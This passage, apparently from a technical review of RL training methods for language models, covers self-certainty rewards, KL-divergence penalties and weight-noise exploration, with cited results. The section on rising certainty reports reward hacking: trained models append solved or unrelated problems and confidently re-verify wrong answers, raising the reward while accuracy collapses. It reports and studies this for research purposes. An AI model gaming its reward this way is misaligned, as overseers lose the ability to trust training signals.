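Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall as a shift from too little confidence to too much. Before any training, for example, Qwen3-1.7B correctly worked out a product of sines but then kept proposing checks until it hit the length limit. Losing some of that hesitation helps such a model finish. As training continued, words such as "but", "wait" and "check" became still rarer, and the model more often settled on its first idea. The mathematics model kept improving, which fits the rule that greater certainty helps when a model's most likely answers are mostly right.

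They also offer a proof that rewarding self-certainty lowers entropy. The derivative of self-certainty with respect to a token's logit is p(a) − 1/V, so following it raises the logits of likely tokens, which lowers entropy according to the covariance formula. But the proof applies to a trainer that adjusts the weights to increase self-certainty directly, whereas Intuitor scores finished rollouts and reinforces the ones with higher scores. When Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods, the model collapsed under direct optimization but stayed stable under Intuitor. Entropy did fall in the experiments that used self-certainty as a reward, but the proof doesn't explain why.

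Self-certainty is not consistently a safer reward than low entropy. Zhao and colleagues found that an entropy reward damaged their Qwen2.5 models sooner than self-certainty did. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with Qwen2.5-3B, but their Qwen3-4B reached 78.8% on MATH500 after 80 steps with the entropy reward, compared with 52.2% with self-certainty.

### When certainty rises and accuracy falls

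A model can learn to raise its self-certainty score without solving more problems. When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, the trained model learned after about 100 steps to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This easy text raised the answer's average self-certainty. They reported that scoring with the current model prevented this.

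Intuitor's settings may only delay a collapse in accuracy. In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept those settings but trained for 300 steps, about six epochs. Accuracy rose sharply in the first epoch and later collapsed as the model learned to append unrelated questions. Over the run, self-certainty had almost no correlation with accuracy on the training problems, so someone without the correct answers could not have detected the failure from this reward.

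The clearest figures come from Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor on the MATH dataset:

| Step | Self-certainty | Token entropy (nats) | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55.03 | 0.096 | 73.4% |
| 80 | 61.54 | 0.028 | 0.0% |

The rise of 6.5 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities across the vocabulary fell by a factor of about 670. Entropy could fall by only another 0.096 nats, but self-certainty has no upper bound, so the model could keep increasing its reward by making unlikely tokens even less likely. Accuracy also fell to zero in a run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while self-certainty rose from 33.3 to 36.0.

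One of the paper's examples is a problem that requires the proper divisors of 284. At its best checkpoint, the model listed them correctly. At its last checkpoint, it computed that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 out of the list, then repeatedly "verified" the incomplete list. Self-certainty was higher for this wrong solution (101.6) than for the earlier, correct one (93.7).

Lu and colleagues also constructed a small mathematical model in which this rise and fall is inevitable. A policy initially takes a vague branch 80% of the time, the correct branch 19%, and a wrong branch 1%. Its continuations are least certain after the vague branch and most certain after the wrong one. At first, rewarding self-certainty moves probability from the vague branch to the correct one, whose share rises to 52%. Probability then shifts to the wrong branch, and the chance of a correct answer falls towards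 zero while expected self-certainty keeps rising. The example proves that such a collapse is possible and shows why early gains can't establish that a reward is safe, but it doesn't prove that language models fail for this reason.

Changing the size of the rewards didn't solve the problem. When only the two most certain rollouts in each group of eight earned a reward, accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%. Lu and colleagues propose comparing rollouts separately at ten levels, from their most certain tokens to their least certain. A rollout has to win at eight or more of the ten levels against at least three quarters of its rivals, so a few very confident stretches aren't enough. The method also ignores rollouts shorter than 550 tokens, so the model can't raise its score by writing very short answers. On Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 45.3% at the end of training, compared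 with 43.5% for Intuitor's best checkpoint.

### The same reward on code

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026), which shares two authors with Intuitor, found that short answers were the main failure. The researchers trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems, using self-certainty and three other confidence rewards. Over 100 steps, self-certainty rose from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2 in these runs, and responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. With GRPO and real tests, self-certainty ended at 24.5 and responses at about 5,300 tokens.

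GRPO reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench by step 100, while the self-certainty run had dropped to 9.3% by step 200. Responses became shorter in these runs, whereas they became longer in the mathematics runs. Both changes raise self-certainty, which is averaged over tokens, because longer responses add easy text and shorter ones leave out uncertain reasoning.

The damage also limited what the model could learn afterwards. The code study continued training from several checkpoints of the self-certainty run, using GRPO with real tests for 40 more steps. Accuracy reached 15.1% from the step 50 checkpoint, about the same as GRPO from scratch, but only 12.0% from the step 105 checkpoint. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the loss of entropy, which leaves too little variation between rollouts to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained to minimize token entropy had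 fallen to a similar entropy by step 105 and still recovered to 14.8%.

In mathematics, training briefly with Intuitor before GRPO may even help. Zhao and colleagues got 67.2% on MATH500 from one epoch of each, compared with 64.4% from two epochs of GRPO. This is weak evidence because it is a single comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model. On code, the early checkpoints only matched ordinary GRPO.

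### Reading self-certainty in a run with verified rewards

Self-certainty can also rise when a verifier supplies the reward. Zhao and colleagues found that it was higher on MATH500 after GRPO than before. But the rise isn't necessary for learning, since GRPO improved accuracy in the code study while self-certainty barely changed.

Self-certainty may rise because the model is learning, assigning higher probability to steps it now gets right as validation accuracy improves. It may instead rise because the model is producing a narrower range of solutions, even if accuracy on a single attempt still improves. Self-certainty alone can't distinguish these cases, because concentrating probability on one correct solution raises it whether or not the model can still find others.

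Self-certainty can also rise because the model becomes more confident in wrong answers. A verifier partly protects against this because it rewards a confident wrong answer no more than a hesitant one. But when every rollout in a problem's group fails, they all have zero advantage, so training on that problem doesn't correct the mistake, and training on other problems can still make the model more confident in it.

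Logging self-certainty separately for correct and incorrect rollouts makes confident errors easier to detect, and the verifier already provides the labels. In the code study, training on self-certainty raised it for both groups and left them harder to tell apart than after GRPO. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on MATH500, where self-certainty distinguished correct from incorrect answers better in the model trained with Intuitor than in the one trained with GRPO. Their runs were short and hadn't collapsed, so a clear gap early in training doesn't guarantee one later. As with token entropy, the comparison works best among rollouts for the same problem.

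## What does KL divergence measure, and does a KL penalty help or hinder exploration?

Self-certainty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution. Most other uses of KL divergence in RLVR compare the policy with another model. GRPO's objective includes a penalty on the policy's divergence from the reference model, and researchers disagree about whether this penalty preserves the variety of a model's outputs or stops it from finding anything new. They disagree partly because KL divergence can be measured in two directions and estimated in several ways.

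### Two directions

For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. The order of the distributions matters because the first one supplies the weights. Reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), weights each outcome by its probability under the policy, while forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), uses its probability under the reference model.

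When the models are close, the directions nearly agree. For a policy of (0.5, 0.5) and a reference of (0.4, 0.6), both are 0.020 nats. They differ widely when one model has almost no use for a strategy that the other uses half the time:

| Change from the reference model | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equal strategies falls to one in a million | 0.69 | 6.2 |
| A one-in-a-million strategy rises to one half | 6.2 | 0.69 |

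A reverse penalty is therefore small when the model loses a strategy and large when it adopts a new one, while the opposite is true of a forward penalty. For this reason, researchers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering", where a mode is a region of high probability.

### Drift, update size and noise

In papers and training logs, KL divergence can measure three different things. Drift is the divergence between the current policy and the reference model. Update size is the divergence between the policy before and after an update, and KL-Cov penalizes this divergence for a few tokens. Methods that add random noise to the weights also measure the divergence between the clean policy being trained and the noisy copy that generates the rollouts.

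Small updates can add up to a large drift. If ten updates each widen the logit gap between two initially equal options by 0.1, each update has a KL divergence of about 0.001 nats from the policy before it, but the final policy has a divergence of 0.11 nats from the original.

KL divergence measures how far a policy has drifted from the reference model, not how much it explores. Suppose the reference model uses strategy A for 10% of its solutions and strategies B and C for 5% each. A policy that always uses A and a policy that splits evenly between B and C have both drifted by log 10, or 2.30 nats, though the second uses twice as many strategies. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) describe the extreme case in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If one text earns the highest reward, the policy that maximizes reward alone always writes that text, so it has no variety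 even though it may be very far from the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* reports that drift sometimes jumped in NVIDIA's long training runs while validation scores had stopped improving.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Computing the divergence between two models' complete solutions would require a sum over every possible text, so trainers estimate it from the policy's own rollouts. If r is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, the two usual estimators are

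k1 = −log r

k3 = r − 1 − log r

For the policy (0.5, 0.5) and the reference (0.4, 0.6), they give:

| Sampled token | r | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | +0.223 | 0.023 |
| Second | 1.2 | −0.182 | 0.018 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

k1 and k3 both average to the true reverse KL, because r − 1 averages zero under the policy. But a single k1 value is about ten times the true KL in magnitude and can be positive or negative, while k3 is never negative and here stays close to the true KL.

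The trainer adds up the token values over a whole rollout, and their errors add up too. Over 1,000 independent choices like this one, the true divergence is 20.4 nats, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 6.4 nats with k1 and 0.09 nats with k3. Real tokens aren't independent, because an early choice changes the context of every later token. Two rollouts that make different early choices can therefore have very different totals, and a group contains only a few rollouts to average over.

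The advantage of k3 disappears once the policy almost never samples one of its options. If the reference is (0.5, 0.5) and the policy is (0.999, 0.001), the true reverse KL is 0.69. In 999 samples out of 1,000, k3 is 0.19, and in the other it is 493. k1 is much less noisy, with values of 0.69 and −6.2. A log based on k3 can therefore understate drift for a long time and then spike because of a single token.

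### What the penalty does to the model

An estimator with the right average value can still push the model in the wrong direction. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two places to put the estimate. The trainer can subtract it from the reward as a plain number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with fully on-policy data:

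| Estimator and place | Gradient matches reverse KL on average | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | No | Collapsed |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | No | Stable |

When the k1 estimator of KL divergence is used in the loss, its gradient averages exactly zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the model close to the reference model. The configuration with the correct gradient also produced the most accurate models, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain.

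When k3 is in the loss, as in GRPO, a penalty that papers describe as reverse KL can act, token by token, as forward KL. The penalty's gradient for a sampled token is (1 − r) times the gradient of that token's log-probability, where r is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Over the policy's samples, the part multiplied by 1 averages to zero. In the part multiplied by −r, averaging cancels the policy's probability and leaves the reference model's, which gives the gradient of forward KL at that position. In the example of the nearly lost option, the gradient raising that option's logit is 0.499 under forward KL and 0.007 under reverse KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) appears to describe the same effect with the names "forward" and "reverse" swapped. It calls the effect incidental and warns that it is generally undesirable, especially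 when the divergence is high.

A KL penalty in the loss also does not account for how a token affects the rest of the solution. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by subtracting a penalty from each token's advantage, equal to β times the sum of k1 over that token and all later tokens in the rollout. This lowers the advantage of an early token that leads to text with low probability under the reference model.

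They found that subtracting the penalty from the reward made training collapse on all three of their models, which seems to contradict the stable result for k1 in the reward. The likely reason is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. When every rollout in a group is correct, this division turns tiny KL differences into full-sized advantages, as it does with diversity bonuses. Shah and colleagues used a method that compares each reward with the average of the others, without dividing by the standard deviation.

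### Theory in favour of a penalty

Korbak and colleagues give the policy that maximizes expected reward R minus β times reverse KL:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When every correct solution earns the same reward, their probabilities all grow by the same factor, so they keep the proportions they had in the reference model. The KL penalty also need not reduce accuracy much. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time and β is 0.04, the odds of success grow by a factor of e²⁵, and the ideal policy almost always succeeds. With β = 1, it succeeds only 2.7% of the time.

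Without the KL penalty, nothing in the objective favours keeping several correct solutions. In the simple model that Dang and colleagues analysed, the policy is then certain to collapse onto a single good action if the learning rate is small enough, under both GRPO and the simpler REINFORCE algorithm. In the proof, the bad action's logit only ever falls, so its probability goes to zero. The odds against whichever good action is ahead shrink on average at every update, and random fluctuations break any tie.

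With a KL penalty, any policy that REINFORCE converges to provably keeps the good actions in their original proportions to one another, so the penalty preserves variety but can't create it. For example, if two good actions start at 30% and 10%, the ratio between them ends at 3 to 1.

The collapse theorem describes what happens as training continues forever and gives no timescale for a real run. As the bad action disappears, nearly all of GRPO's groups have zero advantage, so the last stages of the collapse could take an extremely long time. The theorem's model also gives each action its own logit, whereas solutions in a language model share weights.

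In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result for finding paths through a network. They prove that, without a KL penalty, the variety of paths is expected to keep shrinking even after training accuracy reaches 100%. Their small transformer ended with one path for each pair of start and end points, and its accuracy on new pairs declined as variety disappeared. The proof assumes a policy gradient that gives correct paths a reward of 1 and does not subtract the average reward. GRPO would stop updating once training accuracy reached 100%, because every group would have zero advantage.

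With the penalty, the same transformer kept many paths but had lower training accuracy, and a stronger penalty increased both effects. In the analysis, the penalty prevents valid steps that are rare in the starting model from vanishing, but it also limits how common they can become. This helps when the starting model is already good and hinders training when it is weak, which may explain why experiments disagree.

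### Reasons to drop it

DAPO's developers dropped the KL penalty so that the model could move further from the reference model, and *Scaling Up RL* lists DeepCoder, VAPO and Skywork-OR1 as other projects whose developers argued for removing it. The asymmetry of reverse KL supports their argument, because the penalty is largest when the model adopts a strategy that the reference model almost never uses.

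NVIDIA's researchers reply that this reasoning applies to base models, whereas their own model had already learned to write long solutions from a stronger model. They kept a KL penalty with β = 0.0001, 1/400 of DeepSeekMath's value. In their comparison, this penalty slowed entropy collapse, as did Clip-Higher and an adaptive entropy bonus.

Yao and colleagues trained only base models, and their results don't follow that rule. The table gives average pass@16 on six mathematics benchmarks, computed from their scores:

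| Model | Before RL | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | Future-KL method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 36.2% | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.5% | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 55.6% | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

On all six benchmarks, the ordinary penalty helped the 4-billion-parameter model and hurt the largest model. These results don't fit the idea that the penalty mainly holds back weak models, since the largest model should then have benefited most. For the largest model, changing how heavily the penalty penalizes each token made a bigger difference than removing it. The paper's error estimates come from resampling the models' answers, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

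### Resetting the reference model

Even with a KL penalty, a policy can move far from its starting point over a long run if the trainer periodically resets the reference model to a recent copy of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* did this because the KL term came to dominate the loss as drift grew, which limited further changes to the policy. When the researchers extended their first run without a reset, the model's score on Codeforces, a set of programming problems, dropped sharply. After a reset, training with the same settings continued to improve validation scores.

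The reset also cleared the optimizer's stored gradient averages, which could have caused the instability. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the new reference model. Later resets coincided with changes to the data, the rewards or the number of rollouts, so they are even harder to interpret.

Resetting the reference model also changes the distribution that the penalty pulls the model towards. If two strategies start out equally common but the split is 80 to 20 at the reset, the penalty then pulls the model towards 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50. Repeated resets can let a model lose variety in stages, even though drift is penalized within each stage.

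### Forward or reverse?

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025) attributes part of the fall in pass@k to reverse KL and proposes a forward KL penalty instead. Its method, DPH, first samples the starting model eight times on each training problem. Problems that the model solves at least six times (seven for Qwen models) go into a rehearsal set, each with a correct solution. On these problems, DPH estimates forward KL from the stored solutions and trains the model to keep them likely. On all other problems, it uses ordinary RLVR without a KL penalty.

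A second version uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in SQL, and trained Llama and Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on mathematics. Bird is the SQL benchmark that matches the training data, and Spider covers other databases. The last three columns average pass@k over several mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64:

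| Method | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Llama trained on SQL, tested on maths | Llama trained on maths | Qwen trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| DAPO | 69.0% | 76.7% | 52.6% | – | 68.0% |
| Reverse KL | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% | 49.6% | 68.0% |
| DPH, forward KL | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% | 54.4% | 70.4% |
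| DPH, Jensen–Shannon | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% | 54.2% | 70.7% |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL did equally well, and both beat training without a penalty. Forward KL did better than reverse KL on other databases and on mathematics, where it prevented most of the forgetting. The very low mathematics score with reverse KL is puzzling, because penalizing distance from the starting model shouldn't make a model forget more than training without a penalty does.

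The comparison changes more than the KL direction, because DPH also rehearses only correct solutions and applies no penalty on harder problems. The amount of rehearsal matters. When the Jensen–Shannon version rehearsed every training problem, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the starting model's score, but accuracy with the most probable answer fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's 58.5%.

The mode-seeking explanation is also incomplete. The optimal policy under a reverse KL penalty keeps all correct strategies in the same proportions as the reference policy. Reverse KL forces a choice between modes only when the model can't represent all of them, which is unlikely for a large language model. The more plausible problem is that reverse KL barely raises an option's logit once its probability is near zero, so a training run of ordinary length may never restore it.

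Yao and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With k3 estimates, average pass@16 over the six benchmarks was 52.4% for reverse KL and 47.8% for forward KL, which was worse than using no penalty. They suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. When they subtracted an average KL value from the estimates, reverse KL scored 47.9% and forward KL 46.4%. This change lowered the reverse KL score about as much as switching to forward KL did, so the result is weak evidence about which direction is better in general.

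The source of the samples could explain much of the conflict. DPH takes its solutions from the starting model, so a strategy that the policy has abandoned still appears in the training data. Yao and colleagues estimate forward KL from the policy's own rollouts. In the example where the policy uses an option once in 1,000 samples and the reference uses it half the time, the true forward KL is 2.76, but their estimator would give 0.15 on 999 of the samples and about 2,600 on the other. If the policy never samples the lost strategy, the penalty can't bring it back. The studies also differ in their tests. DPH's largest gains came outside the training domain, while Yao and colleagues tested only mathematics.

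### Matching a distribution over rollouts

Both of those studies measure divergence from the starting model. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a target distribution based on reward. Its method, DMPO, gives each rollout in a group a target share proportional to exp(R/α). The policy's share for each rollout is proportional to the exponential of the rollout's average log-probability per token. The loss adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to GRPO's objective.

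If two of four rollouts earn a reward of 1, the other two earn 0, and α is 1, the targets are 0.37 for each success and 0.13 for each failure. Two equally good solutions have equal targets, so the less likely one gets the larger push. The team presents the squared-error loss as an approximation to forward KL, but it is a different loss, chosen because forward KL's gradients can explode. The target covers only sampled rollouts, so DMPO can't recover a strategy that the policy no longer produces.

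DMPO averaged 44.5% on six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 42.5% for GRPO. On optimization puzzles such as finding a short route through many cities, DMPO's solutions reached 43.9% of the quality of a conventional solver's, and GRPO's reached 40.1%. On versions of the puzzles with images, DMPO reached 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%.

These scores measure the quality of solutions rather than their variety, and DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's. GRPO's responses had also shrunk to fewer than 200 tokens, while DMPO's stayed at around 400, so part of the gain may come from avoiding that failure. The team's argument that reward maximization leads to a single solution fits these puzzles well, because the puzzles' rewards depend on quality and one solution can be strictly best. In ordinary RLVR, all correct solutions earn the same reward, so the objective doesn't favor any one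 of them.

The choice of target also explains why the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) associates forward KL with forgetting. It compares supervised training, which minimizes forward KL from new data, with RL, which minimizes reverse KL to a reward-based target. Covering the new data takes probability away from what the model knew before, whereas RL can shift towards the reward without disturbing older knowledge. DPH uses the model's own earlier solutions as the data to cover, so forward KL protects them.

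## How does noise in the weights make a model explore?

Parameter-space noise moves the policy in a random direction. Before the model generates rollouts, the trainer adds a small random number to each of many weights and keeps those numbers fixed until the rollouts are finished. The rollouts therefore come from a slightly different model, while training updates the original.

### Origins in robot and game control

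*Switching Isotropic and Directional Exploration with Parameter Space Noise* (2018) credits Rückstieß with the first study of this idea, and warns that equal noise in every direction can be inefficient in large networks. Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, applied it to deep networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Such agents usually explored by adding randomness to each action, so they could react differently each time they met the same situation. Plappert and colleagues instead drew noise once, at the start of each attempt at the task:

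θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and each weight gets an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For the rest of the attempt, the perturbed network responds to the same situation in the same way.

Parameter noise helps most when a task needs a long run of matching choices. An agent that must take 20 steps to the right succeeds about once in a million attempts if it flips a coin at every step, but half the time if it flips once and keeps going in that direction. In a test of this kind, agents with parameter noise solved far longer chains than agents that explored through random actions. Plappert and colleagues note that the test is unusually favourable, because going right is always correct. Noise would help less if each position needed a different action.

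On a simulated running task, agents with other kinds of noise learned to flip onto their backs and wriggle forward, while agents with parameter noise learned a better way to move. On two tasks with rare rewards, swinging up a pole and driving a car up a hill, only parameter noise produced a successful policy. Parameter noise still failed on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

Evolution strategies also perturb the weights, but they learn only from the total reward that each perturbed network earns. Plappert and colleagues' agents beat evolution strategies on 15 of 21 Atari games with 25 times less data. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, with noise of 0.001, the rewards for a perturbation and its exact opposite were only weakly correlated when each model generated new text. A single reward is therefore weak evidence of whether the noise was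 useful, but a method that learns from the tokens of successful rollouts doesn't need that evidence.

### What temperature cannot do

Venkatkrishna and colleagues point out that noise in the weights changes the logits themselves, so it can change which next tokens the model ranks as most likely. A higher temperature evens out the tokens' probabilities but preserves their order.

Suppose a solution requires the model to choose its second option at five points, where the first option has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. Noise shifts the gap between the two logits by 0.81, in either direction with equal probability. A shift toward the second option swaps the two probabilities, and a shift toward the first lowers the second option's probability to 0.23.

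| Source of variation | Chance of choosing the second option all five times |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.0% |
| Temperature of 2 | 1.8% |
| Unlimited temperature | 3.1% |
| New logit shift at every choice | 1.2% |
| One logit shift kept for all five choices | 3.9% |

The last two rows use shifts of the same size, so the difference between them comes entirely from keeping the shift fixed. In a real model, infinite temperature would also make every nonsense token as likely as the two sensible options.

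The example assumes that the same noise pushes all five choices in the same direction. A robot can return to an earlier situation, but a language model's input gets longer at every step. Noise that makes an algebraic approach more likely in one sentence might make it less likely in the next.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, argue that the model's choices at different steps tend to be correlated because they all depend on the same altered weights. With extra token noise, by contrast, the chance of still following the original line of reasoning falls exponentially with length, and late steps lose their connection to early ones. Their proof guarantees the correlation only if the effect of the altered weights outweighs a term that grows with the chance that ordinary sampling has already left the original line. The proof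 is therefore weak for long solutions, because that chance is close to 1 after hundreds of tokens.

### PSN-GRPO, step by step

Bai and colleagues brought parameter-space noise to RLVR with a method called PSN-GRPO. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. It copies the clean policy and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the copy's weights.
2. The perturbed copy generates eight rollouts for each of 512 problems, sampling tokens at a temperature of 1.
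3. The verifier scores the rollouts, and the trainer computes GRPO's advantages.
4. The trainer gives each token a weight to correct for the fact that the perturbed policy generated it.
5. It updates the clean weights and draws new noise for the next batch.

One perturbed copy of the model generates all 4,096 rollouts, so the eight rollouts in a group differ only because of token sampling. The noise adds variety between batches.

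Random noise can still make a rare solution easier to find. Suppose the noise is equally likely to raise or lower the solution's log-probability by 3 nats. The success rate then becomes either about 20 times higher or about 20 times lower, which averages to about ten times the original rate. A solution that the policy finds once in 10,000 attempts without noise would appear about once in 1,000 with it. The benefit should be smaller in practice, because real noise probably lowers a correct solution's log-probability more than it raises it. The benefit also disappears on easy problems, because a success rate of 90% can rise by at most 10 percentage points but can fall by up to 90.

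### Correcting for the perturbed policy

The clean policy learns from text that it didn't write. PSN-GRPO therefore multiplies each token's term in the GRPO objective by

wₜ = min( π_θ(token) / π_θ̃(token), C )

where π_θ is the clean policy, π_θ̃ is the perturbed one, and C is 10. This is truncated importance sampling. A token with a probability of 0.3 under the clean policy and 0.6 under the perturbed one gets a weight of 0.5, because the noise made it appear twice as often as it should. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, the ratio is 500 and the cap reduces it to 10, which stops one token from dominating the update.

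The importance-sampling correction weakens the update on the tokens that made the rollout different. If noise raises the probability of the first token of a new approach from 1% to 50%, that token's weight is only 0.02, so the update barely reinforces it. But the ratio is computed separately for each token and doesn't include the probability of the preceding text. Once the new approach has begun, the clean and noisy policies may assign similar probabilities to the tokens that follow, which keeps their weights near 1. The clean policy should therefore learn to carry out a new approach faster than it learns to start one.

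In Bai and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correction raised average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks from 74.3% to 76.9% when training with noise. Ordinary GRPO scored 74.7%, so uncorrected noise gave no advantage by this measure. This conflicts with another result in the same paper, in which uncorrected noise beats GRPO at 16 or more attempts. The correction made almost no difference to ordinary GRPO, as expected when the same policy generates the text and learns from it.

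### Setting the noise from a KL target

The same σ can have very different effects on different networks, and the effect can change as training proceeds. Plappert and colleagues therefore adjusted σ according to how much the noise changed the agent's actions. Bai and colleagues' first scheduler copies this rule. After each batch, it measures the KL divergence of the perturbed policy from the clean one, d = KL(π_θ̃ ‖ π_θ), averaged over positions, and sets the noise for the next batch:

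σₖ₊₁ = β·σₖ if d ≤ δ, and σₖ/β otherwise

The target δ is 0.03 and β is 1.01. The scheduler also keeps σ between 0.8 and 1.2 times its starting value.

This version scored 75.1% at pass@256, below the 77.1% for noise fixed at σ = 0.004. Bai and colleagues blame the one-batch delay, since noise that suits a batch of hard problems may be wrong for an easier batch that follows. But each adjustment changes σ by only 1%, for example from 0.0040 to 0.00404, so the delay can hardly explain a loss of two points.

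### Setting the noise from two probe rollouts

The second scheduler adjusts the noise before the perturbed policy generates anything. The clean policy first writes two probe rollouts for each problem. The scheduler computes the semantic similarity of each pair and averages it over the batch. It also averages the self-certainty of the probes and rescales this value to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest batch averages so far:

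indicator = average similarity + (SC − SC_min) / (SC_max − SC_min)

If the indicator is at or above its historical average, the model is writing similar solutions with high confidence, and the scheduler multiplies σ by 1.01. Otherwise it divides σ by 1.01.

Suppose the pairs in a batch of three problems have similarities of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.81, which average 0.88. The batch's self-certainty is 21, and earlier values ranged from 15 to 25, so the rescaled value is (21 − 15)/(25 − 15) = 0.6. Adding this to the average similarity gives an indicator of 1.48. If the indicator's historical average is 1.40, this batch is above it, so σ rises from 0.0040 to 0.00404, and the perturbed policy generates the batch with the new noise. If the next batch has an indicator of 1.30, σ returns to 0.0040.

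The scheduler doesn't use KL divergence because two rollouts give too noisy an estimate of it. It sets one noise level for all 512 problems, so it can't add more noise only for those whose probes are nearly identical.

The scheduler may also mostly raise the noise. Self-certainty often increases during training, and each new maximum gets a rescaled value of 1, which pushes the indicator above its historical average. After 19 increases in a row, σ would reach its upper limit of 0.0048 and stay there. Bai and colleagues compared the scheduler with fixed noise of 0.004, so some of its advantage could come from slightly larger noise. Adding a run with fixed noise of 0.0048 would test this.

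Two extra rollouts for every eight add 25% to the generation work, which suggests a slowdown of about 17%, but the measured slowdown was only 8%. Bai and colleagues think the short probes run on processors that would otherwise sit idle until the longest rollouts finish.

### Where to add noise, and how much

Bai and colleagues compared adding noise to all of Qwen2.5-7B's layers, to only the output layer that produces the logits, and to only the MLP layers, which process each token's representation between the attention layers. With the best noise level for each option, adding noise to the MLP layers gave the highest average pass@k at 128 attempts and above.

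They chose the MLP layers partly because Plappert and colleagues had found it useful to normalize the signals between perturbed layers. If a unit adds up 3,584 inputs, each of size 1, independent noise of 0.004 in its weights changes the sum by about 0.004 × √3584 = 0.24. Inputs ten times as large would make the change ten times as large. Normalization keeps the inputs at a similar size in every layer, so the same σ can work for all of them. But standard Transformers also normalize the inputs to their attention layers, so the case for choosing the MLP layers rests on the experiment.

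Noise of 0.004 or 0.005 gave the best balance between performance with few attempts and with many. Increasing it to 0.006 improved average pass@128 and pass@256 but lowered pass@1. The best level also depended on the benchmark. More noise helped at large k on OlympiadBench and Minerva, but tended to hurt on the two AIME sets, which should have benefited most if weight noise helps most with long and difficult reasoning.

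### Results against GRPO

These are the average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the five benchmarks:

| Method | Pass@2 | Pass@4 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.7% | 48.7% | 74.7% |
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.004 | 43.6% | 50.0% | 77.1% |
| Noise set by KL target | 42.5% | 48.7% | 75.1% |
| Noise set by probe rollouts | 44.1% | 50.6% | 79.5% |

The probe scheduler's lead of 4.8 points at pass@256 includes gains of 4.7 points on OlympiadBench and 5.9 on Minerva. These benchmarks have hundreds of problems, so their gains are better evidence than the 9.1-point gain on AIME 2024, where the probe scheduler was 2.8 points worse than GRPO at two attempts. Each method has only one reported run, with no error bars.

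The results were much weaker for another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, where fixed noise of 0.001 lowered pass@1 from 33.8% to 31.9% and raised pass@256 only from 72.0% to 72.5%. The detailed results list gains at pass@256 on four benchmarks, including 2.7 and 3.7 points on the AIME sets, but omit AMC 2023. The averages imply that pass@256 fell by about 5 points on that benchmark, or two problems out of 40.

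Bai and colleagues also combined noise with pass@k training. Average pass@256 rose from 76.4% to 79.1%, so the two methods can work together. But the probe scheduler had reached 79.5% without the pass@k reward, so the combination wasn't clearly better than the best version of noise alone.

### Results against temperature

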